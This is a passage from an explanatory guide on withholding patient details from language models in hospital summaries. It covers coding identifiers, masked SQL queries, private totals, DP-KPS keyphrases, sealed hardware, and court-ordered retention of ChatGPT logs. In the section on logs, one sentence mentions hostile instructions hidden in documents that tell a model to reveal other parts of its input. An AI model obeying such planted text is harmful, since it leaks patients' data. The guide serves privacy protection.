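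A value can also reach the model after the prompt is sent. Many systems let a model call other software, such as a database, and then add the results to the model's input. If the model searches for patients with the rare disease and the database returns the engineer's row, the model has everything in that row. Error messages can also contain values. A database that tries to convert a column of names into numbers may report that it can't convert "Keller, Robin", and many systems pass such messages to the model so it can correct its query. A hospital that wants to withhold a value therefore has to control everything that other software returns to the model.

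### Five designs

The designs differ in how much of the engineer's note reaches the model.

| Design | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Codes | "PERSON-7, a 43-year-old retired engineer from PLACE-3, entered hospital on DATE-1" |
| Query from column names | A question and a list such as "stays: admitted, discharged, ward" |
| Protected totals | "Returned with infection: 13" |
| Private keyphrases | About ten medical terms, drawn partly at random |
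| Own or sealed hardware | The whole note |

With codes, software on the hospital's computers works both before and after the model:

1. It finds the identifiers and replaces each one with a code.
2. It stores the codes and the real values in a table that never leaves the hospital.
3. It sends the coded note to the model, which writes a summary containing the codes.
4. It looks up each code in the summary and puts the real value back.

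The model may damage a code by rewording it, or invent a new one. The software in *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a value only if the code matches an entry in the table and passes a second check against stored details about that entry. Otherwise, the code stays in the text, and the doctor sees it instead of a wrong name. Swapped codes are harder to catch. If the model writes that PERSON-8, the engineer's spouse, has the disease, the code is valid, so the summary will name the wrong patient.

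Codes protect only the identifiers that the software finds and replaces. In *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a suspected identifier goes to the model unprotected if the detector's confidence is below a threshold and the identifier isn't in a high-risk category. Having a language model write the cleaned prompt can be worse. *Prεεmpt* (2025) reports that Papillon, a system that does this, passed characters' identities to the remote model in 80% of cases when answering questions about long texts.

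Codes can replace values that the model only has to copy to the right place, but not values it has to interpret. The model can't infer the engineer's 26-day stay from DATE-1 and DATE-2, or anaemia from LAB-3. Ordinary software can calculate the length of stay beforehand and put that number in the prompt instead of the dates.

### Queries written without the data

If the answer is in a table, the model can write a query for it without receiving any rows. It gets the question and the names of the tables and columns, and writes the query in SQL, the standard database language. Ordinary software then runs the query inside the hospital and gives the result to the person who asked, not to the model. For the average stay, the query can be one line:

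SELECT AVG(discharged - admitted) FROM stays

The question and the column names can also be sensitive. *MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who asks how many patients with a positive HIV status were admitted to a certain hospital. The prompt reveals that the database has a column called "hiv_status" and that "positive" may be one of its values. A question about Robin Keller's stay would reveal that Keller was a patient.

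A small model on the organization's own computers matches words in the question to tables, columns and values, and MaskSQL replaces those words with symbols. The doctor's question becomes "How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?", and a large remote model writes a query using the same symbols. MaskSQL then restores the real names and corrects small errors, such as the word "positive" where the column contains a 1.

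Abedini and colleagues tested MaskSQL on 300 complex questions from a public benchmark. With every name and value masked, 55.7% of its queries gave the right result, about 5 percentage points more than the best small model working alone. Large remote models that received the unmasked question were the most accurate. Lighter masking raised MaskSQL's accuracy by 7 points, but the share of sensitive words it masked fell by 27 points.

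More than four in ten fully masked queries were wrong. A manager's questions are usually simpler, and newer models would probably do better, but a wrong query can still return a believable number. If the hospital asks the same questions every month, someone can check each query once and reuse it. The hospital also has to protect the results, since two correct averages can reveal one patient's stay. A query can't show why patients returned if the reasons are recorded only in free text.

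### Totals and keyphrases in place of the notes

A hospital can also do all the counting first and use the remote model only to write the summary. Staff or a local model assign each patient a reason for returning, and software adds up the reasons. The software then drops totals below a minimum size or adds noise, as Razeghi's system does, before the remote model receives anything. If a clerk sent the exact totals and told the model to round them, the exact totals would be in the provider's logs. A minimum size is weaker protection than noise because it doesn't stop anyone from subtracting one large total from another. Noise limits what the subtraction reveals but makes the totals less accurate.

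Nagesh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts*, try to preserve more of the notes than a list of totals can. Their method, DP-KPS, gives the remote model keyphrases chosen under differential privacy:

1. Start with a public vocabulary, such as 400,000 terms from a medical glossary. Count the terms that occur in the notes, add noise, and keep about 1,000 of them.
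2. Turn the notes and the terms into vectors, and give each term a noisy score for how many notes lie close to it.
3. Draw a sequence of ten terms, favouring those with high scores.
4. Ask the model to write a medical record that contains these terms, and repeat with new sequences.

Before the noise, the score of a term is

Score = (1/n) × Σ e^(−d²)

where n is the number of notes and d is the distance from the term to each note. A note at distance 0 adds 1 to the sum, while a note at distance 2 adds only about 0.02. One note among 4,000 can change a score by no more than about 1/4,000, so a term that is close only to the engineer's note will hardly stand out. The total ε is the sum of what the first two steps use.

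To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers on the synthetic texts and tried them on real ones. One classifier had to recognise patients with heart conditions from hospital records, and another had to sort encyclopedia summaries into 14 topics.

| Training texts | Heart conditions | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| DP-KPS, ε = 6 | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| DP-KPS, ε = 10 | 71.7% | 80.4% |
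| DP-KPS, ε = 15 | 72.2% | 85.1% |
| Original texts | 76.0% | 97.0% |

The loss on hospital records is only about 4 points, though guessing would score 50%. With the same number of prompts, a version of private evolution did no better than guessing, and it needed ten times as many to match DP-KPS at ε = 15. However, the privacy guarantee is weak. Even at ε = 6, a 1% suspicion that someone's record was in the data could rise to 80%.

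Like other synthetic records, these texts are fictional. In one of the encyclopedia examples, the keyphrases included 1944 and 1929, and the model wrote about a musical duo that formed in 1944 and released its first album in 1929. Nagesh and colleagues add that nobody has found a way to privately generate the numbers in medical records, such as blood results, together with the text. DP-KPS could therefore help the department train software to recognize a common condition, but it could not help summarize the department's notes.

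### A private machine for the full record

The remaining design lets the model read everything but keeps the note from the company that would otherwise process it. The hospital can run an open model on its own computers, or it can rent sealed hardware, where the processor encrypts its memory so that the company operating the machine can't read it:

1. The processor signs a statement that identifies the program it is running.
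2. The hospital checks that this is the program it expects, and encrypts the note so that only that program can read it.
3. The model summarizes the note inside the sealed memory and sends the summary back encrypted.

This withholds the note only from the provider. The model still receives the name, town and disease and can copy them into the researcher's summary, so the hospital has to check the output as carefully as before. With sealed hardware, the hospital also has to trust the processor's maker and make sure the program doesn't keep its own logs.

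Local models may be less capable. Abedini and colleagues found that models small enough for a single graphics card often failed on complex queries. Summarizing a discharge note is a different task, so a hospital should test it separately. Cryptographic methods can let a model compute on data that stays encrypted, but they require far more computation.

### Court orders for ChatGPT logs

Even if a summary contains no protected values, the prompt used to produce it may stay in the provider's logs for years. Documents can also contain hostile instructions telling a model to reveal other parts of its input, but these instructions can expose only what the model has access to.

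A copyright case shows that neither the user nor the provider fully controls how long logs last. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the ordinary paid versions, and businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for schools and universities, or businesses with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers.

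District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), it had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. If an American clerk had pasted a discharge note into a personal ChatGPT account that June and deleted the chat the same day, OpenAI would still have had to keep the model's summary of the note.

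The plaintiffs also wanted to read an older set of logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) says they asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million without identifiers. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only those that a search had linked to the plaintiffs' work, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations (200 to 1,200) might support their claim that ChatGPT recites articles word for word.

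Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, finding that the smaller sample, the removal of identifiers and a court order restricting use of the logs protected users well enough. The judge also found no rule requiring the least burdensome method. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) notes that the ruling also relied on users having voluntarily disclosed their chats to OpenAI, which gave them a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls had been secretly recorded. This reasoning applies poorly to a patient, who did not choose to give OpenAI the note, but reviewers of 20 million logs are unlikely to separate the patients from the users.

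The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, and that it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed the identifiers. Removing only the names would not protect a patient like the engineer.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that these were anonymous conversations that had only recently come to light, and that the parties still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy. That July, the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

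The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes another case, a ruling of 3 December 2026 in lawsuits over a mass shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's chats sealed, but the judge set their public release for 8 December and allowed only narrow redactions, for example of advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications, but failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT. The case is exceptional because the chats were central evidence and the press had already published many of them. The judge also noted that no person or public body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. Patients whose notes were in a provider's logs might not claim one either, since they might not know the logs existed.

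None of these orders was about hospital records, and the 2025 order would not have covered a hospital with a zero data retention agreement. The greater danger is an employee using a personal account. As Data Privacy and Security Insider points out, the employer may not control how long such an account keeps data, or even know what the employee submitted.

### Four questions before sending a value

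In principle, a hospital should send a raw value to the model only if withholding it would probably do more harm:

P(error without the value) × harm of the error > P(exposure) × harm of exposure

If the law forbids sending the value, this comparison doesn't matter. Otherwise, a hospital rarely knows these four quantities, but it can estimate them roughly by asking four questions:

1. **Does the task need the exact value?** If not, the hospital should remove it or make it less specific. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) includes a prompt with a similar rule for each private detail: remove it if possible, otherwise replace it with something as generic as possible, and keep it only if neither works. If the reader needs the value but the model doesn't, as with a patient's name, software can add it afterwards.
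2. **Who reads the result?** If the reader isn't entitled to the value, it shouldn't be in the prompt. An instruction to leave it out is too weak a safeguard, as the tests by Hughes and colleagues showed.
3. **Who keeps the input?** If the provider stores prompts, the hospital should assume that a court may later order their disclosure. It needs a contract without retention, a private machine, or a prompt that would do little harm if strangers read it.
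4. **Can a miss be undone?** A miss can be an identifier that gets out or a medical fact that gets lost. If nobody could correct it in time, a person has to check the text before anyone uses it, or the hospital has to choose a design that doesn't depend on finding every identifier.

The answers for the department's three readers are quite different.

| Question | Treating doctor | Outside researcher | Manager |
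|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values needed | Doses, dates, allergies, test results | The disease and the order of events | None |
| Reader's entitlement | Everything relevant to treatment | Not the engineer's identity | Only figures for the department |
| Where the input should stay | In the hospital or on sealed hardware | In the hospital until someone has reduced the note | In the hospital, except for protected totals |
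| A miss that nobody can undo | A lost allergy | An identifying detail | An exact figure that exposes a patient |

When the summary is for a doctor, the full note should go to a model running on the hospital's own hardware or on sealed hardware. If only a remote model is available, the hospital can replace the name, record number and town with codes and send the medical values unchanged, under a contract that forbids the provider from retaining the data. In both cases, ordinary software should copy the allergies and current doses from the record into a fixed part of the summary, so they don't depend on the model's output.

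If the summary is for the researcher, someone should reduce the note before the model receives it. The reduced version would give the disease, the age as "forties" and the timing as "antibiotic on day 3, rash on day 5". It would leave out the name, town, spouse and former job so that the model can't copy them. The disease has to stay because it is the subject of the research. People who know the engineer may still recognise the case, so the hospital shouldn't send the summary without a contract with the researcher and either the engineer's permission or another legal basis.

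A model outside the hospital can write the manager's summary from protected totals, without reading any notes. A checked query can calculate the average stay, but that average needs protection too. If the software counts every stay longer than 30 days as 30, one patient can change the total by at most 30 days. Adding noise with an average size of 30 days to the total then gives ε = 1, provided the number of patients isn't secret. With 40 patients, this noise shifts the average by about 0.75 days, which is tolerable for planning beds. Someone who compared two such reports to work out the engineer's stay would usually be wrong by weeks.

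### When withholding harms the patient

Doctors may object that a summary with missing values is dangerous. If a redaction tool deleted a patient's drug allergy, the next doctor might prescribe that drug. Replacing values with codes can also cause harm. If the model swaps DOSE-1 and DOSE-2, the software will insert each real dose next to the wrong drug, and the summary will look correct.

Withholding a whole collection of records can also lead to deaths. Nagesh and colleagues describe a real hospital where deaths from one condition rose unexpectedly. The hospital wanted an outside organization to build a model to predict which patients were at risk, but nobody at the hospital knew how to make the records private. For a year, the hospital shared no data and the rise in deaths went unaddressed. The account doesn't show that better data would have saved these patients. It also supports having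 a working privacy method more than it supports sending out raw notes, because the hospital's problem was the lack of such a method.

The hospital should not withhold a value from the model when the reader is entitled to it and will act on it, and when losing it could injure the patient before anyone notices. Doses, allergies and treatment dates in the doctor's summary meet these conditions, so the hospital should protect them by choosing where the model runs and who receives the text. The engineer's name and town don't meet them, because software can restore both after the model has finished. Nothing in the manager's summary meets them either, because nobody will treat a patient based on an average length of stay. If the hospital has neither a private machine nor a suitable contract, a staff member should write the doctor's summary from the original note.
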